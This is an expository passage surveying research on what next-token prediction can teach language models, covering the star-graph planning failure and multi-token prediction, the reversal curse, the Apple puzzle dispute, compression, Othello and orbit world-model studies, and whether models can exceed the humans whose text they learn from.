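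17 → 90 → 31 → 74 → 22

The input lists the links in random order, such as "31 74" and "17 42", followed by the start, 17, and the goal, 22. The correct output is 17, 90, 31, 74, 22. The easy way to find it is to work backward. Only 74 leads to 22, only 31 leads to 74, and only 90 leads to 31, so the first step must be to 90.

Teacher forcing lets the model predict most of the answer without working backward. When it predicts 31, its input already contains the correct previous point, 90, so it can find the link that begins with 90 and copy the other end. The same trick gives 74 and then 22. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

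Copying fails only for the first step, because two links begin with 17. To choose between them, the model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal. The later points spell out the arm, so they could have taught the model to do this, but it already predicts them by copying and has almost nothing left to learn from them. It therefore has to learn the entire backward search from one token. If the search takes l operations and the model has C candidates for each, there are Cˡ combinations, and one wrong operation usually ruins the result. As with parity, a nearly correct method predicts no better than a guess, so gradient descent has no signal to follow toward the correct one.

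The researchers trained a small transformer, GPT-2 Large and Mamba (a network that is not a transformer) on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the percentages of paths that GPT-2 Large got completely right when each path had five points:

| Training method | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
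| Answer written from goal to start | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Whole answer predicted from the graph alone | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

The top row shows the score a model would get by picking an arm at random. The other two networks did about the same with ordinary training, although all three had fitted these training sets perfectly.

Further tests support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. With the correct first step, the small transformer completed even paths of 40 points with high accuracy, so accumulating errors did not cause the failure. Training GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step took away the copied tokens, but the model still guessed because it needed what those tokens could have taught it.

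### Repairs and multi-token prediction

The simplest fix is to write the answer backward. This keeps next-token prediction and teacher forcing, but makes each step follow directly from the previous one. However, someone has to know in advance which order makes the steps easy.

The method in the table's last row replaces the earlier answer tokens with identical dummy tokens, so the model has nothing to copy. It is less dependable. GPT-2 Large scored zero when the two arms had 20 points, and the networks trained from scratch failed on nearly every graph. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method worked inconsistently.

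Multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, keeps the true earlier tokens but asks for several future ones at once. The network has k output heads, and head m predicts the token m places ahead. At each position t, the loss is the average over the heads:

−(1/k) × [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

With two heads, the model in the example has to predict both 90 and 31 after seeing only 17. It can't copy 31 from the link that begins with 90, because 90 isn't yet in its input. At test time it uses only the first head and writes one token at a time.

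Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that two heads were enough for 100% accuracy on graphs with two arms of five points, after training on half a million examples. Ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used.

They explained the difference mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer and a path of three points (start, middle and end). The second head has to predict the end, which is already in the prompt, so it gives the first layer a clear training signal to attend to the end. The second layer can then learn to find the middle, which is the point that links to the end. In ordinary training, each layer's signal depends on what the other has learned, and the layers fail to learn this arrangement. The proof covers only this small case, but an eight-layer network showed similar attention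 patterns on larger graphs.

Multi-token training does more than block the copying trick. Huang and colleagues also tested it on trees that branch at every point, where a model can't copy the next step. With enough data, ordinary training began to work on these trees, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must find values that make a formula true, accuracy rose from 10.4% with one head to 87.5% with seven. On Countdown, which asks for a target number made from given numbers, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Large models trained with multi-token prediction include DeepSeek-V3.

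A current model that writes a chain of thought could solve this puzzle by tracing the path back from the goal before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the problem affects training on ordinary text. They suspect it affects stories, where a writer has to plan a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it, but they had no direct way to test this.

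### Facts in one direction and likely wording

The reversal curse is a model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite direction from its training text. Next-token training on "A is B" teaches the model to produce B after A, but not A after B. Berglund and colleagues, who coined the term in 2023, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Most texts about Tom Cruise's mother, for example, start from Tom Cruise. When the fact was in the prompt, the models could use it in either direction, so the failure was in recall.

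The cause is still present in any model trained left to right on text that states a fact in only one order. Users of current assistants may seldom notice the failure, because famous facts appear in both orders and the assistant can search for others. The 2023 scores don't indicate how often it happens now.

*Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues (2023), showed that models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. The decoding rule doesn't depend on the sentence, but a model that is unsure of a letter falls back on what usually comes next, as log loss trained it to do.

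McCoy's team repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better, but was still more accurate on likely text. Newer models may have reduced the effect further. The effect should be smallest where models can run a program, since a decoding program's output doesn't depend on how likely the sentence is.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. The team used four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

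"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with versions that answered without a chain of thought. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without it did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which scores reached zero, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

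In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen replied that models can't write out solutions longer than their output limit. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 164,000 tokens at five tokens a move, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could write one. His objection explains the failures on the largest puzzles, but Shojaee and colleagues say that the collapse began well below the limit.

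Another reply was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. Six or more pairs can't all cross if the boat holds only three people. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) calls these impossible cases a serious flaw in the test, and a score of zero on them doesn't measure reasoning.

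Sinha and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the models knew the method but slipped while carrying it out. LeCun's formula shows how this could look like a collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it solves 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. This accounts for the steep fall in accuracy but not for the shorter chains of thought.

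The models in Apple's study are now obsolete. GPT-5 carried out 2,100 steps of addition only months later. Addition is an easier task, but the result makes a general limit of a few hundred steps unlikely. A current model with tools can also solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a few lines of code.

### Where the fault lies

Each repair changes only one part of the system, which helps locate the fault. Multi-token prediction fixed the star graph failure with the same kind of network and examples, which suggests that the training objective was at fault. But reversing the answers also fixed it without changing the objective, so the order of the data is partly responsible too. The bias toward likely wording also comes from the objective, because a model that is unsure of the rule can lower its log loss by relying on the general frequency of words.

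The transformer architecture explains fewer of these failures than its critics tend to assume. Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed on the star graph task in the same way. The clearest architectural failures follow from the proven limits of a single pass, and a chain of thought eases them. The accumulation of errors depends mostly on how people run a model, because checks and retries reduce it without changing the model's parameters.

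The reversal curse is largely a fault of the data, since the text doesn't contain the missing direction. *Process vs. Product*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, describes a wider gap in the data. Models saw finished books and working programs, but little of the editing and debugging behind them. In the post's example, GPT-4 failed at long multiplication ten times out of ten. The post expressed doubt that models would soon learn to reason step by step through complex work. Many now do, after training that goes beyond finished texts.

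The impossible river crossings and the overlong lists of moves are faults of test design. The smaller Tower of Hanoi puzzles are harder to classify. They had solutions that fitted within the length limit, and the models still failed. But a final score doesn't show whether a model lacks the method or made one mistake in a thousand moves. To find out, a tester would have to restart the model from a correct position after each mistake and check whether its next move was right.

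## Does good prediction require a model of the world?

A model that gets every next move right may still be following rules of thumb that work only on the puzzles it was trained on. Some researchers argue that a model that predicts well across many subjects can't be relying only on such rules, because it would have to understand those subjects to predict them all well.

### The detective's last page

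The best-known version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. His example, recorded in the online note *predicting the next word leads to real understanding*, is a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the criminal on the last page. To predict the name, a reader has to have followed the clues. In the interview transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says more generally that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that compresses it really well learns some representation of the process that produced it. Williamson similarly concludes from the missing symbol in Hartshorne's proof that any system that is very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding.

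Whether predicting a detective novel very well requires solving the crime depends on how low the loss has to be. Suppose the novel has eight suspects and 100,000 tokens, and a model loses 2 bits on a typical token. If it can't tell who did it, it gives each suspect a probability of 1/8 and loses 3 bits on the culprit's name. Solving the crime would lower its total loss from about 200,000 bits to about 199,997. Learning grammar, style and the characters' habits reduces the loss far more, so a model can have an excellent average loss and still be very bad at working out who did it. It could also predict the name without solving the crime, such as by picking the least suspicious character or recalling a review that gave the ending away.

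### Prediction as compression

Sutskever talks about compression because it is the same task as prediction. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes arithmetic coding, the method that connects the two. Arithmetic coding divides the numbers between 0 and 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each token a share equal to its probability. It then divides the actual first token's share among the possible second tokens, and so on.

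The earlier three-token text, whose tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, gets an interval of width 0.1, say from 0 to 0.1. The sender transmits just enough binary digits to pick out a stretch inside that interval. Here 0000 is enough, because every binary fraction that starts with those digits is at most 0.0625. The text's log loss is 3.32 bits, and the code is 4 bits long. With exact arithmetic, the code is never more than about two bits longer than the loss, however long the text is. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the tokens.

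Conversely, any compression program can serve as a predictor if continuations that lengthen the compressed file less get higher probabilities. A continuation that adds 3 bits gets a probability of 1/8.

Delétang and colleagues used this method to measure the generality of language models. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed small greyscale pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format made for images, compressed the same pieces to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format made for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. A 3.2-million-parameter transformer trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the images, so not every text predictor can compress images well.

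These figures leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that its parameters should strictly count toward the length of the code. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. It shrank one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, or to 1,408.9% with the parameters included. (The sender and receiver could instead train identical networks as the data arrives, so that only the training program counts, but Delétang and colleagues found this too expensive for their models.)

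Counting the parameters matters because a big enough model could "compress" a file by memorising it. Memorising doesn't help with new text, so a low loss on new text is better evidence that the model has learned something general. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites evidence that models that compress better also do better on other tasks. Still, gzip, an ordinary compression program, shrinks the same Wikipedia file to 32.3% of its original size by exploiting repeated strings and common symbols, without any grasp of what the text is about.

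### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that weighs every explanation a computer could carry out. Each program q that makes predictions gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence x is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the programs give it:

S(x) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

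Suppose the sequence so far is 01 repeated ten times. The program "repeat 01 forever" fits, and so does "repeat 01 ten times, then print zeros". If the second program is 10 bits longer, it has 1/1,024 of the weight of the first, so another 01 is predicted with much higher probability than zeros.

No term in the sum is negative, so S(x) is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

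−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

If a 1,000-bit program describes the true source, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most 1,000 bits more than that of a predictor given the source from the start. This limit is the same whether the sequence has a thousand tokens or a billion.

This partly supports Sutskever. The true process is among the explanations, and programs that predict worse soon lose their weight. But two programs that predict the data equally well keep the same relative weights, which depend only on their lengths. If one program moves the planets along ellipses and another calculates the pull of gravity, a record of the planets' positions may never distinguish between them. The guarantee also covers only predictions of the sequence, so a program that predicts well may still answer other questions wrongly.

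Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) explains that some programs run forever without producing the sequence, and no general procedure can identify them all, so a computer can only approach the true sum from below.

A trained transformer only loosely approximates this ideal. It doesn't search through programs, and its computation per token and context are limited. The log loss on its own doesn't penalise long solutions, so a thousand special-case rules score as well as one law if they predict equally well. Training may favour simple solutions anyway, but the formal argument can't establish that, so researchers have looked inside trained networks.

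### A board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs all over the board.

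The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a disc went, such as E6. The researchers gave the network no information about the rules, the colours of the discs or the board's grid layout. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

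To test whether the network tracked the board, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from the numbers inside the network. In this case, the fact was the state of one square. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board. They altered the numbers in the later layers until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and let the network finish its prediction. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and counted those wrongly included or left out. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. In 1,000 positions that no legal game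 can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is hard to explain by memory of any kind, because no game in the training data could have contained those boards.

Later work strengthened the finding. The original probes needed a hidden layer, but *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes a follow-up study that got below 10% error with simple weighted sums. It did so by predicting whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. Yuan and Søgaard also trained seven language models on the game. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to about 3% to 6%, which would be high for a model that had the full rules.

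### Orbits without gravity

Othello-GPT's training task most obviously required a model of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that predicts well has also learned what produces its data. It uses planetary orbits because the history of their study is so well known. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and predicted them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force, and his law also applied to problems that had nothing to do with predicting orbits.

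Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote the planets' positions as tokens, rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

They then trained the network further to give the force on each planet. By Newton's law,

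F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already computed something like this would need only a few examples. This one produced poor forces for our own solar system after seeing 1% of the true values. With a larger set of examples, the researchers used software to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a simple model received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law.

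A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, so its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. Vafa and colleagues supplied the missing information by giving the network two force readings from every solar system in the test, which is enough to determine the masses' contribution. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, and again got a nonsensical law.

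They ran a related test on Othello. They gave random yes-or-no labels to board positions, trained a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it then treated two move lists alike when they led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. The Othello-trained network was also worse at telling different boards apart, and tended to lump together boards that allow the same next moves. Its original training rewarded only predicting which moves were allowed next, and attention lets a transformer use the whole list of moves at every step, so it may never need to represent the complete board.

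### Kepler's network and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to representing numbers as tokens. A network has to learn from examples which number tokens are close in value, and they found that the orbit network had learned this only roughly. Without an accurate representation of distance, it couldn't have computed a force that depends on distance.

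They trained new networks on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates with a little random noise so the networks would learn to cope with their own errors. The results depended on how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

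A little mechanics explains why. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ current position + (current − previous) + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms come directly from the input, leaving only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions has to calculate the acceleration, while one given a hundred can fit a curve to them and extend it.

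The long-context network did learn a coherent model of its world, which was Kepler's. It also predicted better than the Newtonian network, because an error in one point distorts a curve less when the curve is fitted to many points. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that better prediction leads to the deeper explanation, since here the shallower one predicted better. The Newtonian network also had help from people who already knew that two positions are enough. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so their result doesn't show that either network would pass Vafa and colleagues' test.

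### Telling a world model from a bundle of shortcuts

Part of this dispute is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) gives a working definition from research on the inner workings of networks, in which a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in that sense. A stricter definition also requires that the model can use the representation for questions outside its training task, and the orbit network did not meet that requirement.

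The most direct test is to ask a new question whose answer depends on the same facts. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to predict which colour had more discs, among other tasks. The networks that had been better at treating identical boards alike also learned these tasks better. The extra training can fail for reasons unrelated to what a network has already learned, so a comparison with an untrained network is more informative than the raw score, because it shows whether the earlier training helped.

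Another test is to change one fact and see whether everything that depends on it changes too. Editing the Othello boards did this inside the network, but it can also be done from outside. For example, if a star suddenly lost half its mass, a model that used Newton's law could halve the force and continue, while a model that fits ellipses would keep predicting the old orbit until it had enough data from the new path.

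Shortcuts also tend to fail on cases unlike the training data. The integration model could integrate 30 cos(39x) but not 17 cos(83x), so it had not learned the rule for cosines. Removing one opening from the Othello training games was a milder test than it seems, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The remaining games probably still included some of the positions that follow that opening. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would handle orbits unlike any in its training data and that a curve-fitting model would fail.

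A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Othello experiments used different networks trained on similar data, but together they suggest that a transformer can represent the board almost correctly and use that representation to choose the next move, yet may not build on it when trained further to answer a new question. If so, it is more useful to ask which questions a model can answer with its world model than whether it has one.

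The evidence for large language models is also mixed. Liu and colleagues cite work that recovered a rough map of the world from the numbers inside a language model. Vafa and colleagues cite experiments in which language models inferred facts that were only implied across scattered training documents and then used them in other tasks, which looks like real transfer. They also cite studies that found separate rules of thumb in networks trained on Othello and arithmetic. By November 2025, Sutskever sounded less confident about how far the learning carries over. Patel (2025), in *Ilya Sutskever*, quoted him as saying that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

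### One network, many tasks

A model that can do many tasks may have found structure that the tasks share, or its training data may have covered every task. Chawla and colleagues built a case where we can tell which. They trained each transformer on two games, usually ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, trapped discs disappeared instead of changing colour. In another, the rules were the same but the squares' names were scrambled.

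The networks used the same underlying board structure across games. Edits based on probes for ordinary Othello changed the board in the variant games nearly as well as edits based on the variants' own probes. For the scrambled game, the network represented this structure along different internal directions. The similarity between the two sets of directions was only 0.03 before a rotation and 0.98 after it, while random directions reached only 0.68 after the same treatment.

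This is good evidence that a single network can share structure between tasks without being explicitly trained to. But these games were closely related and played on the same board, and sharing didn't improve play, since the mixed networks predicted about 0.5% worse than those trained on one game. Less closely related tasks may share little. Yuan and Søgaard found that models pretrained on ordinary language often learned Othello more slowly than the same models trained from scratch. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 chose illegal moves 74.4% of the time if it had been pretrained on language and 49.2% if it had not.

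In other cases earlier training clearly helps, as pre-training on web text helped T5 with reading comprehension. Both explanations probably apply there, since web text shows how English works and contains many of the facts that the questions are about. Chinchilla's success with images and speech is harder to explain by coverage, because it was trained mainly on text. It may have learned to find patterns in whatever is in its context, which doesn't require any knowledge of photographs.

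Breadth is therefore weak evidence about how a model will do on a task unlike any in its training data. The cleanest test is to leave a subject out of training and count how many examples the model then needs to learn it. Researchers can do this with board games, but it is much harder with a large language model, whose training data touches on almost every subject people write about.

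## Is a predictor of human data limited to human ability?

People wrote almost all the text that language models first learn from, which suggests that the models cannot exceed human ability. If training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, the best possible model would write exactly as people do, mistakes included. More data or a larger network would make it imitate people more closely, but not make it more capable than they are.

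This argument conflates the level of skill a model needs to predict people with the level it shows in the text it produces when it continues a sequence, and the two can differ greatly.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting a text can take much more skill than writing it. He imagined a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer only has to pick two primes and multiply them, but a predictor, which sees the product first, has to factorise it.

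Suppose a text gives the product of two 300-digit primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer's computer can multiply the primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. There are about 10²⁹⁷ primes of this length, so a model that can't factorise the product has a log loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first factor. A model that can factorise it loses at most 1 bit, for guessing which factor the writer put first. A model can therefore reduce its log loss by factorising such numbers, which no human can do.

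Yudkowsky didn't expect language models to factorise large numbers. His other examples are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token. People also make mistakes, and a model with a low loss has to predict which ones. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to play that person's errors without being equally error-prone herself.

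Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested how much the order of the data matters. By Shannon's measure, a pair of items contains the same information whichever comes first, but a learner with limited computing power can find one order much harder. They used a row of on-or-off cells that change by a fixed rule, rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to run backward. A transformer that saw the starting row predicted the row eight steps later with the lowest possible loss. When it had to predict the starting row from the later one, its loss stayed above the minimum.

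In another experiment, the model learned a skill that the source of its data didn't use. A program generated each sequence of 512 symbols from a different table, which gave the probability of each symbol given the one before it. The model saw the table with some entries removed, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to estimate the missing entries from the symbols so far, and its final loss matched that of a predictor that does this. The program had the full table, so it never estimated any probabilities. Finzi and colleagues see the same difference in Sutskever's detective story, because the novelist can choose the murderer first and never has to deduce who it was.

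### What an incentive leaves open

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", but several people objected in the discussion of his post. One commenter pointed out that the title is a claim about what the models are, while the examples only show what their training task is. Another objection was that he compared perfect prediction with ordinary human competence. People also predict things, such as what their eyes will see next, and nobody does that perfectly either. The lowest possible loss on a task is weak evidence of the loss that a network of a particular size and design will reach.

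Defenders replied that the argument concerns the direction of improvement rather than the end point. After a model reaches human ability, becoming more skilled still lowers its loss. Yudkowsky accepted a reading of this kind, which also applies to practically any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. This refutes the claim that human authorship alone sets a ceiling on ability, but it doesn't show that any network will exceed human ability.

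Whether a model can learn a skill that would lower its loss depends on whether partial progress also lowers the loss. A method that almost factorises a number usually gives the wrong digits, so gradient descent gets no signal for improving it, as with parity. Finzi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they hid some of the starting cells in a rule 30 task. The transformer learned to account for every possible setting of the hidden cells, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with their number. A slightly better forecast of an experiment's result, however, gives a slightly lower loss, so superhuman skill is more likely to develop on predictions of that kind, provided the training text contains enough of them.

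### Outvoting the authors

Even a model that predicts people perfectly won't necessarily do better than they do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that it can't beat the best expert when several experts are equally likely to have answered any given question and the model samples its answers from the probabilities it has learned. An ideal predictor then answers like an expert picked at random, so its average score equals the average of the experts' scores.

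The result changes if the model always gives its most probable answer. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A randomly chosen person is wrong 30% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two people are:

P(majority wrong) = 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

The vote is therefore wrong 21.6% of the time. With 11 people, this falls to about 7.8%. A model trained on many people's answers learns how common each answer is, so choosing the most probable one works like taking a vote.

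Users control this choice with a setting called temperature, written τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a chess model gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 makes them 69% and 31%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays the more probable move.

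Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of human chess games from Lichess. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, and two others with limits of 1300 and 1500. The models' input never included the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. By the usual rating formula, even a player rated 1450 would score about 93 points in 100 games against one rated 1000.

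Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning after a move, as estimated by Stockfish, by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonable moves and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common one.

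The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues think its data was not diverse enough, and the moves in common positions varied less than those in the lower-rated games. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. Players rated 1500 may share gaps in their understanding, which voting can't correct.

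Voting can make a shared error more frequent. If 70% of players fall into the same trap, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 falls into it 70% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows that errors can be removed, but gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

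### Combining what different people know

A model can also exceed each author of its training data by knowing what all of them know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) studied this with a network of facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about these people and places. The researchers trained language models on the paragraphs, then asked the models to complete facts.

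In the first experiment, the experts made independent errors. Even when each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. Most experts were wrong about a typical fact, but their wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the correct answer was usually still the most common.

Where non-experts share a misconception, a model can learn the truth only if the people who know it write about the subject more often than the others do. Suppose 90 people have the same false belief about a law and 10 lawyers know the truth. If each lawyer writes about it 20 times as often as each of the others, the text contains 200 correct statements for every 90 false ones. In the experiments, models became almost perfectly accurate when enough experts wrote mainly about what they knew, even if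 each knew only 1% of the facts.

In the hardest test, the model had to give facts that no single expert knew. For example, one expert may know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, but neither can name the author's birthplace from the book's title alone. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts that a single expert could have worked out. It answered 34% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common place in answers of that type. With a chain of thought, it got more than 60% right.

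The answers were new in that no author had known them, although they followed from facts that people had written down. Many useful discoveries may be of this kind, because no researcher can read everything relevant to a problem. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. It also gives no way to recover a fact that doesn't follow from anything people recorded, like the missing telephone number.

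### What a model knows and what it displays

The billion-parameter model could complete nearly all the separate facts, but without a chain of thought it failed about two-thirds of the questions that combined them. A test score can therefore underestimate what a model knows, because the model may not use that knowledge in the test's format.

The same is true of a base model that continues a text by a weak writer. If a school essay contains several arithmetic mistakes, the best prediction may be another mistake. Training rewards the model for telling correct arithmetic from incorrect and for predicting how often this writer gets it wrong. A model that has learned both could still produce a wrong sum after the essay and the right one after a textbook passage.

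In the chess experiments, lowering the temperature made the same network play much better without changing its parameters, which shows how much the way a model is used can matter. The network may only have learned which moves were common, so this doesn't prove that it could identify the best ones. A tester could distinguish these possibilities by giving it positions in which the most common move is bad and checking whether any prompt produces the good one.

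Asking a model for the work of a brilliant mathematician can shift its predictions toward better mathematics, but it can also produce confident text with the same errors. No prompt can elicit an ability that the network didn't learn in training, and a model may fail to learn a skill even when its training objective rewards it. Because performance depends on the prompt, a failure on one prompt isn't enough to conclude that the model lacks the skill.

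### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that human data will hold AI back. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. They believe developers have used or soon will use most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't contain theorems and technologies humans haven't yet discovered.

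Silver and Sutton think that rewarding models for answers human judges prefer also limits what the models can achieve. A judge who assesses a plan without trying it may reject a good idea because it looks wrong. They want rewards based on measured results, such as a student's exam score or the strength of a new material. Their main example of learning from results is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

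Silver and Sutton also argue that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each set of ideas by testing it against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton write, a model becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

But old records can contain evidence for ideas that their authors never had. Kepler worked out from Tycho Brahe's observations that planets move in ellipses. A model trained on Brahe's tables might in principle find this too, since it would improve the model's predictions. The orbit network showed, however, that good records don't guarantee that a model will find the deeper theory. Records also can't settle a question that depends on an experiment nobody has done.

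Sutton went further in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, saying that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He also said they have no ground truth, meaning nothing that shows whether a statement was right, because they have no goal in the world. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward shows whether an action was good.

Yudkowsky's example of the results section partly answers the first point. When a paper describes an experiment and then reports its outcome, predicting the next words involves predicting what happened. If the report is accurate, the text supplies ground truth about that experiment. But Sutton means something closer to the consequences of what the model itself says or does, which the text doesn't supply.

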